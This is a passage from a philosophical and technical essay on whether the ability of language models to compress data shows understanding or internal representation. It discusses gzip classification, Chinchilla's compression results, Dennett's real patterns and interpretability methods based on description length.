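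The main reason for believing step 6 is that a rule can be much shorter than a list of the cases it covers. Addition modulo 97, for example, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers from 0 to 96. Each answer is one of 97 equally common values, so it takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 97) to record. Listing every answer takes about 62,000 bits, but a Python program of 55 characters, or 440 bits, prints the whole table.

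A compressor can also shorten the table without finding the rule. Since a + b equals b + a, it can leave out almost half of the entries, which reduces the table to about 31,000 bits. Gzip can save more if we write the table row by row, because each row is the row above shifted by one place, and gzip can copy 96 of its 97 entries. By a rough calculation, this reduces the table to about 3,000 bits. Gzip thus achieves about 95 per cent of the possible saving without doing any addition.

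Now suppose the questions come in a random order that the recipient already knows, so we only have to send the answers. The answers no longer form rows, so gzip has almost nothing to copy.

| Method | Answers in row order | Answers in random order |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer | 62,000 bits | 62,000 bits |
| List each pair only once | 31,000 bits | 31,000 bits |
| Gzip | About 3,000 bits | About 63,000 bits |
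| Rule | A few hundred bits | A few hundred bits |

If a system answers every question and we can describe it in 1,000 bits, it must be using the rule or something equivalent. But this argument has little force for ordinary networks, because they have enough capacity to memorise the answers. A small network with 100,000 weights at 16 bits each has 1.6 million bits, enough to store the table 25 times.

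The online code is a better test because it counts the bits for each answer before the network has trained on it. If we ignore the symmetry, a network that only memorises needs 6.6 bits for the answer to each new question, or 62,000 bits in all. A network that finds the rule after 3,000 questions needs about 20,000 bits for those and very few afterwards. Hutter recommends online codes for this reason. Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, points out that training a language model is itself such a code if the model predicts each piece of text before training on it.

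### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well language models compress data. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on web pages, books and code. They applied it to a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded English speech. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and it received the data in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, so it could adapt to new material only within a chunk. The older compressors in the table below could use the whole file. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of original size.

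| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with compressor's size included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The paper's abstract reports better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained on text compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the material it has just received. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, had no comparable ability and more than doubled the size of the images and speech.

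The speech result is impressive, but it poses a problem for step 6. Chinchilla's training data almost certainly contained no sound recordings, so it is hard to see how it could have had a model of voices or microphones. More likely, it used simple regularities in the preceding numbers, such as the tendency of neighbouring samples of a sound wave to be close in value. If so, a system can compress data to about a fifth of their size without a model of what produced them.

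Some of the saving on text may come from memory, because Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data. Hutter counts the size of the decompressor partly to prevent this. Chinchilla's parameters, which would be included in that size, take up far more space than the text, as do Llama 2's. In further tests with small networks, Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take more bits than they save.

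Newer compressors show that neural networks can also compress well when the program's size is counted. Hurwitz and colleagues report that the leading entries in a public benchmark are versions of either CMIX, which combines the predictions of many networks, or NNCP, which trains a network on the file while compressing it. The best entry takes up 97 megabytes including the program, or 9.7 per cent of the original size. That is close to the 8.3 per cent that Chinchilla achieves when its parameters are not counted, although the short chunks put Chinchilla at a disadvantage.

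These results establish that networks find far more regularity in text than gzip does, but not step 5, which is about where the extra regularity comes from. Grammar, common phrases and the standard layout of Wikipedia articles could account for much of it.

### Zip files, a stenographer and Kepler

A zip program can compress a book, but nobody thinks it understands what the book is about. Queloz and Beckmann discuss this objection along with a case from astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions to three laws of motion. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by using shorthand and abbreviating recurring terms, but we learn something new about the planets only from Kepler's laws.

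Queloz and Beckmann reply that compression always exploits some structure, though not necessarily the structure we care about. Gzip finds real patterns in how strings repeat. Delétang and colleagues used it to generate data by giving it the left half of each row of a photograph and having it generate the rest. The results were noisier than Chinchilla's, as one would expect from a program that exploits such shallow patterns. The stenographer likewise exploits patterns in Brahe's notation. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can shorten the same data.

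Two changes to the catalogue would distinguish the stenographer's shorthand from Kepler's laws. If we replaced every planetary position with a random one, the shorthand would compress the catalogue as well as before, but Kepler's laws would not compress it at all. If we translated the catalogue into a different notation, the laws would still compress it but the shorthand would not. The shuffled addition table is the same kind of test, because shuffling removes the pattern in the layout but keeps the arithmetic.

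Structure in a notation can be deep, however. Queloz and Beckmann mention the discovery that a single connective, "not both", can replace all the usual connectives of propositional logic. Using only this connective makes ordinary statements much longer, since "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", but the discovery is a real insight into logic. Similarly, a language model that has captured English grammar has learned something much deeper than which words tend to follow each other, even if it has learned nothing about the world.

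On their own account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes prediction and therefore compression possible. Compression is then a consequence of understanding and not the same thing. They describe a learner as trying to minimise

L(D_future | M) + λL(M),

where D_future is the data still to come, M is the model, and λ says how much a short model matters. With λ = 1 and past data in place of future data, this is the two-part code.

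They argue that λ is high for people, because we have limited memories and need to explain and teach what we know. A system trained only to predict has no such need, so they expect its models to be accurate but extremely complicated. This weakens the argument from description length, which relies on the pressure to keep L(M) small to favour a rule over a long list of special cases.

### How much of the claim survives

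I think the identity claim fails, because the stenographer who copies Brahe's catalogue in shorthand saves bits without learning any astronomy. Chaitin could answer that shorthand compresses the catalogue poorly, and that the shortest program for producing it would also use the laws of planetary motion. That is plausible if the catalogue is large enough. But no real compressor is known to find the shortest program for anything so complicated, and one that doesn't find it may have missed the laws.

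The claim still holds in a conditional form. If a code is shorter than any code that ignores the planets could be, whatever produced it must have used something about the planets. This condition is hard to establish because there is no general way to find the shortest code that uses only the notation. In artificial tasks, we can often calculate how much the shallow methods would shorten the code, as with the addition table, or change the data so that those methods stop working. Experiments on simulated orbits and street maps do this with trained networks.

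Even a successful test of this kind would show only that the network has access to the structure, which leaves step 6 open. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that understanding cannot be inferred from predictive success alone, and that it matters how a system handles hard cases and hypothetical changes. Sutskever has also become more cautious about what prediction has achieved so far, saying in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

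## The view that compression shows only statistical regularity

Sceptics accept that language models compress text well, but deny that we can learn much from this about what is inside the models. A system can shorten text by exploiting which strings recur and how often, without any grasp of what the text is about. These arguments show that good compression is not sufficient evidence that a system represents the source of its data, or even that it has found the rule behind the data, but they do not show that language models lack representations.

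### Sorting texts with gzip

The file compressor gzip can sort news articles by topic. Since we know exactly how gzip works, this is a useful test of how much a system's success reveals about what it represents.

The method needs a measure of how similar two texts are. The normalised compression distance (NCD) is based on the space saved by compressing them together. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is x followed by y, then

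NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If y has the larger compressed size, the numerator is the number of extra bytes y takes once the compressor has processed x, and the denominator is the number y takes alone. The result is close to 0 for texts that share almost everything and close to 1 for texts that share nothing. Hurwitz and colleagues illustrate this with the strings ababa, babab and abcefg, to which they assign compressed sizes of 4, 4 and 5 bytes. The first two take 5 bytes together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4, or 0.25. The first and third take 8 bytes together, so their distance is (8 − 4)/5, or 0.80.

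This formula is a practical version of an ideal distance, which is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x) divided by the larger of K(x) and K(y). The ideal distance would reflect any resemblance that a program could exploit, but NCD reflects only the resemblances that the chosen compressor can find.

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new text by computing its distance from every labelled text, picking the k closest and choosing the most common label among them. If k is 3 and the closest articles are labelled sport, sport and business, the new article gets the label sport. The classifier needs labelled examples but has no weights to train.

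Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, combined gzip with such a classifier. They reported that, on six datasets, it was competitive with neural networks that had no pretraining. They also reported that it beat BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on five other datasets that differed from the text language models usually train on. Four of these five were in languages with little digital text.

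Ken Schutte then pointed out in a blog post that the evaluation was wrong. Jiang and colleagues had set k to 2. Ericsson (2023), in *Low-Resource Text Classification*, explains that this is an odd choice because the second closest text adds nothing if it has the same label as the closest, and ties the vote if it has a different one. The code counted a tie as correct if either label was right. If the closest text had the right label for 70 per cent of articles, and only the second closest had it for another 10 per cent, the code would report an accuracy of 80 per cent, although a classifier that followed the closest text would get 70. Sinai (2023), who reimplemented the method, notes that the original code mixed classification with scoring, which made the bias hard to see.

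The method's first author, who blogs as bazingagin, responded with new results computed by breaking ties at random. With only a few labelled examples, gzip still beat every other method on four of the five unusual datasets. On the fifth, Swahili, it lost to multilingual BERT, whose training data included Swahili. With all the labelled examples, gzip came first on only one of the five and did badly on two.

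*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (Opitz, 2023) raises a more basic doubt by comparing gzip with bag-of-words methods, which reduce a text to the words it contains and ignore their order. A nearest-neighbour classifier based on shared words could do better than the gzip version. A simple classifier trained on the words did better still, and both were more efficient than gzip. Because these methods ignore word order, they can't use grammar or the structure of an argument, so vocabulary alone is enough to match gzip's results.

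Articles about football share strings such as "goalkeeper" and "penalty", so the amount of space gzip saves carries information about topic. If we replaced each distinct word, everywhere it appeared in the collection, with its own invented word of the same length, nobody could read the articles, but gzip would sort them about as well as before because the words would still repeat in the same places. If a new article described a football match in words that appear in none of the labelled articles, a reader would recognise the topic at once, but gzip would have almost nothing to match.

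Hurwitz and colleagues report several results that fit this explanation. One related method, which has been particularly successful at classifying malware, skips compression and compares the sets of substrings that a compressor would collect from each file. In their own tests on handwritten digits, joining two images end to end did not help the compressors, and classification failed. When they added the images together pixel by pixel instead, accuracy rose to as much as 88 per cent. Whether a compressor seems to recognise digits therefore depends heavily on how a researcher combines the files.

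Better compression also does not reliably predict better classification. Raising the compression level of one standard program improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations, by 1.6 percentage points on average. But Hurwitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with language models as the compressors, in which how well a model compressed text did not correlate with how well the resulting distances classified it.

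The gzip case shows that a system can succeed at a task we describe in terms of meaning without representing that meaning. However, we know this about gzip only because we can read its algorithm. A language model might sort the same articles in a very different way, and we could not tell from its accuracy whether it did.

### Short codes and short programs

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) raise a similar doubt about language models in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They reject the claim that training a model to predict text is enough to make it approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Training rewards a model only for matching the probabilities of its data, and the loss formula has no term for the length of the program that generated the data. A low loss therefore does not show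 that the model prefers short programs, or that it has found the one that generated the data.

Small compressed files have the same limitation. Gzip shrinks data that repeat, and statistical compressors more generally shrink data with a low entropy rate (the average unpredictability per symbol in a long sequence). They can therefore shrink a record of the biased coin's flips, which follow no rule beyond the bias, but not the generator string, which looks random even though a short program produces it.

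Zenil and colleagues also warn of circularity. If a researcher uses a statistical compressor to check whether a system has found simple explanations, agreement between the two may show only that both detect the same repetition. They recommend comparing sequences that ordinary methods compress equally well but whose generating programs differ in length. A system that tracks the programs should treat these sequences differently.

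Their own experiment used 48 binary sequences, each generated by a simple rule such as a repeating pattern. Each method used the first 16 bits to predict the next 64. One method was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Another was context-tree weighting, a statistical compressor that combines predictions based on the last few bits. Three more searched 11,250 possible rules for those that fitted the first 16 bits, and differed only in how they weighted the matching rules.

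| Method | Next-bit loss | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Rules recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 6.89 | 54.4% | 0% |
| Context-tree weighting | 0.81 | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| Rules weighted equally | 0.70 | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| Rules weighted by program length | 1.81 | 65.4% | 10.4% |
| Rules weighted by another complexity estimate | 3.19 | 71.7% | 37.5% |

Context-tree weighting had a much lower loss than the transformer but predicted the later bits no better. Zenil and colleagues infer that better compression did not give better access to the rule. This comparison is weak evidence, because the transformer had only 16 bits to learn from, and a loss as high as 6.89 comes from confident wrong predictions. If the losses are in bits, guessing 50:50 scores 1, so context-tree weighting had also learned very little. The method with the lowest loss also had the highest accuracy.

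The last row supports them better. That method recovered the most rules despite a loss about four times that of context-tree weighting, so a method can find the rule without compressing well. Weighting rules by program length, the closest method here to Solomonoff's predictor, did worse than weighting them equally.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model with a simple code that predicts the next digit from how often each digit has appeared so far. On any sequence, a mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of 0.10 needs at most log₂(1/0.10), or 3.32, bits more than the code. The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's predictor. Every language model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model needed 4.5 bits more than the simple code, the median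 model 36.5 and the worst 128.

However, the limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight given to the simple code. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the excess of the three best models levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the simple code less weight. The excess of other models kept growing. Zenil and colleagues restrict their conclusion to these sequences and this way of presenting them, and say that the results do not rule out that a neural network can carry out this kind of induction.

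They also concede that a network may learn algorithms whatever its training objective. This is the main reply to their argument, because the objective specifies what a model must achieve but not how. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares calling a language model a pattern matcher to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the river's course. He cites research on how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers traced the answer "Mary" to 26 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and sorted them into seven groups by function. They could not have found this mechanism from the formula for the loss or the model's score on it.

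A system also doesn't need to approximate Solomonoff's predictor to have representations. A pocket calculator doesn't weight programs by their length, but it has internal states that stand for the numbers it adds.

### A blurry JPEG of the web

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. The floor plan of a house labelled three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The copier used lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, and it had stored a single image for labels that looked alike. The wrong numbers were legible, so nothing on the copy showed that they were wrong.

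Chiang suggests thinking of ChatGPT as a lossy copy of the text on the web. It keeps much of the information but not the exact words, and it fills the gaps with plausible, grammatical text. He uses this comparison to explain "hallucinations", the false answers that such models give to factual questions. He also uses it to explain why their answers look original even though, in his view, the models have no real ability to reason.

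Delétang and colleagues measured lossless compression, whereas Chiang considers the weights alone as a record of the training text. His claim that you will never find an exact quotation in them is too strong, since models reproduce some passages word for word. Yetman cites evidence that larger models do this more, especially with text that appears often in the training data.

Yetman accepts the comparison with compression but argues that it doesn't count against representations, because compression may be how they form. A street map, for example, is a lossy record of a city. It leaves out the colour of the houses but keeps the layout of the roads, so it helps a driver on journeys the mapmaker never considered. Similarly, a network that can't store all its training text may keep the information most useful for predicting new text.

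Yetman overstates the connection when he says that a system achieves the minimum description length by minimising its prediction loss, because the loss leaves out the length of the model itself, L(M). His reply doesn't depend on this claim, but it establishes only a possibility. A JPEG is also a product of compression, and nobody thinks the file uses internal stand-ins for the objects in the photograph.

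Yetman cites experiments such as one by Patel and Pavlick from 2022 as evidence that language models do more than store text. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples from one part of the colour spectrum, each pairing a colour name with a numerical code for the amounts of red, green and blue. They then asked the model to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time.

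Patel and Pavlick then changed which code went with which name while preserving the relations between colours, as if rotating a map. The model could hardly have memorised these new pairs, yet it scored 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random. This suggests that the model used the structure of the colour space, although accuracy alone can't show how it did so.

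A sceptic could say that the model merely retrieves the closest case it has stored. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that groups English words by the letter pairs they contain. It was never given "kitty", but translates the word as *chaton* because "kitty" shares several pairs with "kitten". He replies that the translator's categories are representations of features of the input. By that standard the gzip classifier may have representations too, but they would represent strings of letters, not sport or business. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent features of the world or only of text, so his reply does not settle the question that most interests Chiang's readers.

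### Statements without sources

In *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, Kelly argues that training preserves what recurs, but not a traceable connection between a statement and the evidence for it. Phrases like "Smith (2019) shows that" appear in many articles, so a model learns where they belong. But the connection between that citation and what Smith's study found is specific to one text. Because compression does not keep this connection traceable, Kelly argues, a model can produce a perfectly formed citation that refers to nothing. He notes that a JPEG also loses the record of where it came from, but it does not produce sentences that cite sources.

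On this view, larger models will be right more often, but their statements will still not be products of the evidence. Kelly calls this limit the "Grounding Ceiling". He compares the models' statements with a court transcript, which we trust because it comes from testimony and cross-examination, and not just because transcripts are usually right. Kelly argues that if the model had a search tool that found the source, the tool would supply the connection to the evidence, not the compression.

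Compression alone does not support the argument, because it need not break the connection between a citation and the work cited. A zip file of a library preserves both. Even lossy compression can preserve a connection that recurs. Thousands of articles describe what a famous experiment found, and a model can learn to associate the experiment with its result just as it learns other facts. Kelly would answer that getting the result right is not enough, because a scholar who cites a study has read it and judged what it supports. That may be a good reason to distrust a model's citations, but it concerns how a statement is justified, not whether the model represents the fact. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia still represents that fact even if they have forgotten where they learned it.

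Kelly accepts this distinction. In a footnote, he says that his argument is compatible with language models having internal states that refer to things in the world. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, he goes further and describes the models as systems of "representational compression". His evidence there comes from research on the models' internal states, not from how well the models compress text. In some of that research, experimenters altered the models' behaviour by changing those states.

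## The view that a pattern which shortens the description of a system is real

Daniel Dennett's theory of belief would make much of this dispute unnecessary. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) takes a position between the two that philosophers had usually held, that beliefs exist as viruses do and that they don't exist at all. It compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for summarising the forces acting on an object but can't be found by cutting it open. For Dennett, beliefs are patterns in what people do, and a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than an item-by-item record would. If he is right, we could establish that a system has beliefs without finding any internal state that stands for what it believes.

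### Bars and checkerboards

Dennett's first example is a set of six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, to make five black bars. It also added random noise. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, a much shorter description states the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions. Identifying each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 90.

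A list of exceptions stops saving bits well before the bars disappear. In a frame with 25 per cent noise, about 225 dots are wrong, and listing them takes about 2,200 bits. If we instead encode the errors as tosses of a biased coin, they take 0.81 bits per dot, or about 730 bits in total. The bars are then a real pattern if the rule for them takes fewer than 170 bits to state, and whether it does may depend on the language we use. In the noisiest frame, stating the rule only makes the description longer.

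On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists whether or not anyone can come up with the shorter description. If we rewrote a frame in hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, we would probably not notice the bars, but they would still be there. Dennett argues that we cannot shorten just any frame by giving it a name, such as "F", because the naming scheme would have to cover every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so most names would be about as long as the frames.

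Patterns can also be more or less pronounced. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each noisier than the last. Every image takes 65 kilobytes uncompressed. After compression, the clean board takes 1 kilobyte and the others take 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65. The last image doesn't shrink at all, although it might still contain a pattern that the compressor missed.

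The cryptographic generator string discussed earlier is an extreme case. It contains a real pattern, because a short program can print the string, but no feasible method would find that pattern. Dennett also says a pattern is by definition something one could recognise. The string's pattern meets this condition only if we imagine an observer with unlimited time.

### From dots to beliefs

Dennett uses the Game of Life to move from patterns of dots to minds. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Some arrangements move across the grid, such as the "glider", a group of five cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one square further along the diagonal. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer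 out of such arrangements and program it to play chess. A self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells.

Someone who knew only the rule governing the cells would have to calculate the state of trillions of them over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that the cells formed a machine playing chess could work out White's best move and predict what the cells would do next. The prediction would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. Dennett thinks we predict people in the same way. If you throw a brick at someone, you can be fairly sure she will duck, because she sees it coming and doesn't want it to hit her. It would be hopeless to try to predict this by tracing the light from the brick through her nervous system.

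In these examples, however, the pattern mostly saves effort rather than bits. The starting arrangement plus the rule is already a very short description of everything that happens on the grid. Knowing that the machine plays chess may help us describe the starting arrangement, but we can generate the rest without mentioning chess again. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it doesn't measure the saving in effort that matters most to Dennett. A measure with a time limit, such as the one Finzi and colleagues propose, would suit his argument better.

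### Refining the criterion

Researchers have since applied Dennett's idea to much more than beliefs. In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview about a new book on the subject, Millhouse mentions species, star clusters and markets. Dennett treats a high-level model, such as a description of someone's beliefs, as a compressed version of the system's fine-grained behaviour. But Millhouse argues in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

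The chess machine shows why one might doubt that high-level models compress fine-grained data. "Rook takes queen" is short partly because it leaves out almost everything about the cells, and we can't recover their states from it. Similarly, "rain tomorrow" isn't a compressed record of the air molecules. To use such a statement in a lossless code, we would have to add all the bits needed to restore the details, which might leave little or no saving.

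The criterion also lets in too many patterns, because a useful regularity stays useful when we attach irrelevant material to it. James Ladyman and Don Ross therefore proposed in 2007 to count only the patterns we need to reconstruct the data in full. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez argue that this definition does not exclude the unnecessary patterns. A dataset D might consist of three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A₁, A₂ and A₃, joined together and written out twice. D is 1,200 megabytes long, but its shortest description takes only about 600. Given A₁, describing the rest takes about 400, so A₁ is a real pattern in D.

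Now let Q be A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. Q helps us to describe D exactly as much as A₁ does. At 400 megabytes it is also simpler than D itself, so it passes Ladyman and Ross's test as Suñé and Martínez formulate it. Suñé and Martínez instead call Q dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

P makes Q dispensable if P is simpler and Q adds nothing once we have P. A₁ makes Q dispensable. The first half of A₂ is shorter than A₁ but does not make it dispensable, because it does not describe the part of D that A₁ describes. On this definition, a pattern is real if it helps to describe some dataset and no other pattern makes it dispensable for that dataset.

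This definition applies to partial patterns. An ideal two-part code separates all structure in a string from all noise, but scientists usually pick out one regularity at a time, such as CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which a certain pair of letters is unusually common. Suñé and Martínez point out that the definition also makes any random string a real pattern if someone builds a dataset from two copies of it. They reply that only datasets from actual research should count, but don't specify exactly which those are. The same problem arises with neural networks, because a researcher who chooses which inputs to record can make almost any regularity look prominent.

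Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) limits how much interpretation a pattern can require. It requires that a short program be able to compute the mapping from a system's physical states to the states in the model. For example, a stone warming in the sun passes through a long series of physical states. We could make a table that pairs these one by one with the states of a chess computer, and then say that the stone is playing chess. Millhouse's criterion rules this out because the table would be as long as the computation we claim to find in the stone.

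Geometry Matters quotes him as saying that a mapping is simpler if physical states with the same interpretation resemble each other and differ from states with other interpretations. In a calculator, for example, we can read every high voltage as 1 and every low voltage as 0. The Santa Fe Institute reports another of his examples, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. A brain scan covers thousands of points, so a few may match almost anything by chance. Choosing those few is part of the interpretation.

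McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any such criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Oceanographers find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator caused by the Earth's rotation and broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity. The sea is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, for example. Each pattern leaves a different remainder, which we can call noise. Mathematically, we could subtract any string from the data and call the rest noise.

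McAllister also argues that compression can select the wrong pattern. Suppose a real cause produces a pattern P, and the shortest description of some data uses P. By changing the other causes, we could produce new data that a bogus pattern Q compresses better, even though the cause of P is still present and has the same effect. He concludes that we have no basis for calling only some patterns real, and that all of them are real because the world produced every component of the data.

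I think McAllister is right that compression does not identify causes, but his conclusion doesn't follow. We can write a restaurant bill of £70 as £31 plus £39, but that doesn't mean anyone ordered £31 worth of food. Dennett's criterion also excludes more than McAllister allows. If we subtract a random string from the data, we have to describe both that string and the remainder, which takes more bits than describing the data directly.

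### A planet and its orbit

A criterion that does not identify causes is a poor guide to what is inside a system. Suppose we record a planet's position every day for a century. With three coordinates of 32 bits each, the record takes about 3.5 million bits. Six numbers specify an ideal elliptical orbit, and a short program can calculate the positions from them, apart from small corrections for the pull of other planets. The orbit is therefore a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. But the short description is the astronomer's, and nothing in the planet stands for the ellipse.

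If "it adds the two numbers" is a short description of a neural network's answers, we have found a real pattern in those answers. To infer that the network has internal states that stand for the numbers, we need a further premise, which Millhouse's demand for a simple mapping does not supply. For example, a short program can work out the time of year from a planet's position, even though nothing in the planet uses that position to track the time of year.

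Dennett's own frames also show that a short description of data may reveal little about the process that produced it. He made a second set, with the same five bars, by a very different method. He scattered black dots around five centres so that they thinned out gradually on either side. A filter then repeatedly picked three vertically aligned dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority, which sharpened the blurred edges into bars. No step of this process contains the rule "ten black, ten white", although that rule is a good short description of the result.

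We can often tell the two sets apart because the filter puts some edges slightly out of place. Dennett says it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bars. That is sensible if we only want to predict the dots, but not if we want to know how the program works.

### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs does not require such structures. People's behaviour may follow a sensible rule because evolution or learning favoured behaviour that fits it, even if the rule is not written down in their heads. A bird's wing likewise fits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Training could similarly produce a network whose behaviour follows a rule that is not written down inside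 it.

Dennett denies that this means beliefs have no effects. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the meaning of the words predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the letters does. He counts such a pattern as a cause because changing it changes what happens.

A follower of Dennett can also explain why a planet has no beliefs. Saying that the planet wants to stay on its ellipse lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from the ellipse alone. In the case of the woman and the brick, we have no usable alternative to talking about what she sees and wants.

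This is a good defence of attributing beliefs, but it does not show that a system contains representations in the stricter sense, which requires an internal state that the system uses as a stand-in for something else. Dennett's theory is meant to do without such states. It also allows that there may be no deeper fact about which of two conflicting interpretations describes a person's real beliefs, which would be strange for a theory of internal states. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a system for interpreting a woman called Ella. Both systems predict her behaviour well over the years, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, Jones can treat the case as noise, just as Brown does with his own failures.

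Whether a particular state inside Ella led to her decision is a further question that can be investigated. Dennett accepts that a closer look at her brain might have predicted the outcome, but says that this would mean giving up the level of description at which we talk about beliefs. He claims only that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence, not that it is wrong. Such evidence is much easier to get for neural networks, because researchers can read every activation and change any weight.

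### Scoring explanations of networks

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their outputs, have applied a similar criterion to the networks' internal structure. A network can be divided into parts in many ways, and researchers can use description length to rank these divisions.

By 2024, a popular tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers usually preferred dictionaries that needed fewer features at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, object that the extreme version of this is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text, which explains nothing. They recommend the dictionary that gives the shortest description for a given accuracy. If n of the D features are active and the strength of each takes B bits,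 the description takes at most about

n × (B + log₂ D) bits.

For one layer of the language model GPT-2, a typical dictionary has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. Recording which features are active and their values, at 7 bits per value, takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word), while recording all 768 activations at the same precision takes 5,376. This comparison overstates the saving, because the dictionary's reconstruction accounts for only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations. The dictionary itself also takes about 134 million bits at that precision, so using it shortens the total description only after about 34,000 tokens.

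Ayonrinde and colleagues give a figure of 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every text of 128 tokens. This seems to be a mistake, because their formula gives about 2,006 bits, and they appear to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. With the corrected figure, this dictionary gives a shorter description than the raw activations, but not a shorter one than the typical dictionary. Counting the size of the dictionary still rules it out, because no computer could store an entry for every possible text.

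Description length can also show when a dictionary makes needless distinctions. Suppose a network has one feature for text in French and another for text about cooking, each active in a tenth of all texts. A dictionary could add a third feature for French text about cooking and use it instead of the other two whenever both apply. We can compare the description lengths with and without the third feature by the method that Ayonrinde and colleagues use.

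| Dictionary | Both apply in 1% of texts: active features | Bits | Both apply in 9% of texts: active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Three features | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The third feature always reduces the average number of active features, but it shortens the description only if French and cooking occur together often enough. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. Dictionaries with very few features active at a time had entries close to whole digits, and those with many active had small fragments of digits.

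Besides a short description, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person be able to understand each feature separately. A compressed file of activations might be very short, but it would not explain anything to a person. They also do not guarantee that their features are the ones that generated the data.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the principle to a network's weights. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. It looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed for each input. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in one component that spans several layers. Removing that component should then change the output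 only on inputs that require the fact.

For each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the largest contributors, and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One computed more functions than it had neurons, and the method found a separate component for each function, with a small error. In some cases, they also trained the components to reproduce activations inside the network, because components can produce the right outputs by a different computation. A short description that fits the outputs may therefore be wrong about the mechanism, as with Dennett's two sets of bars.

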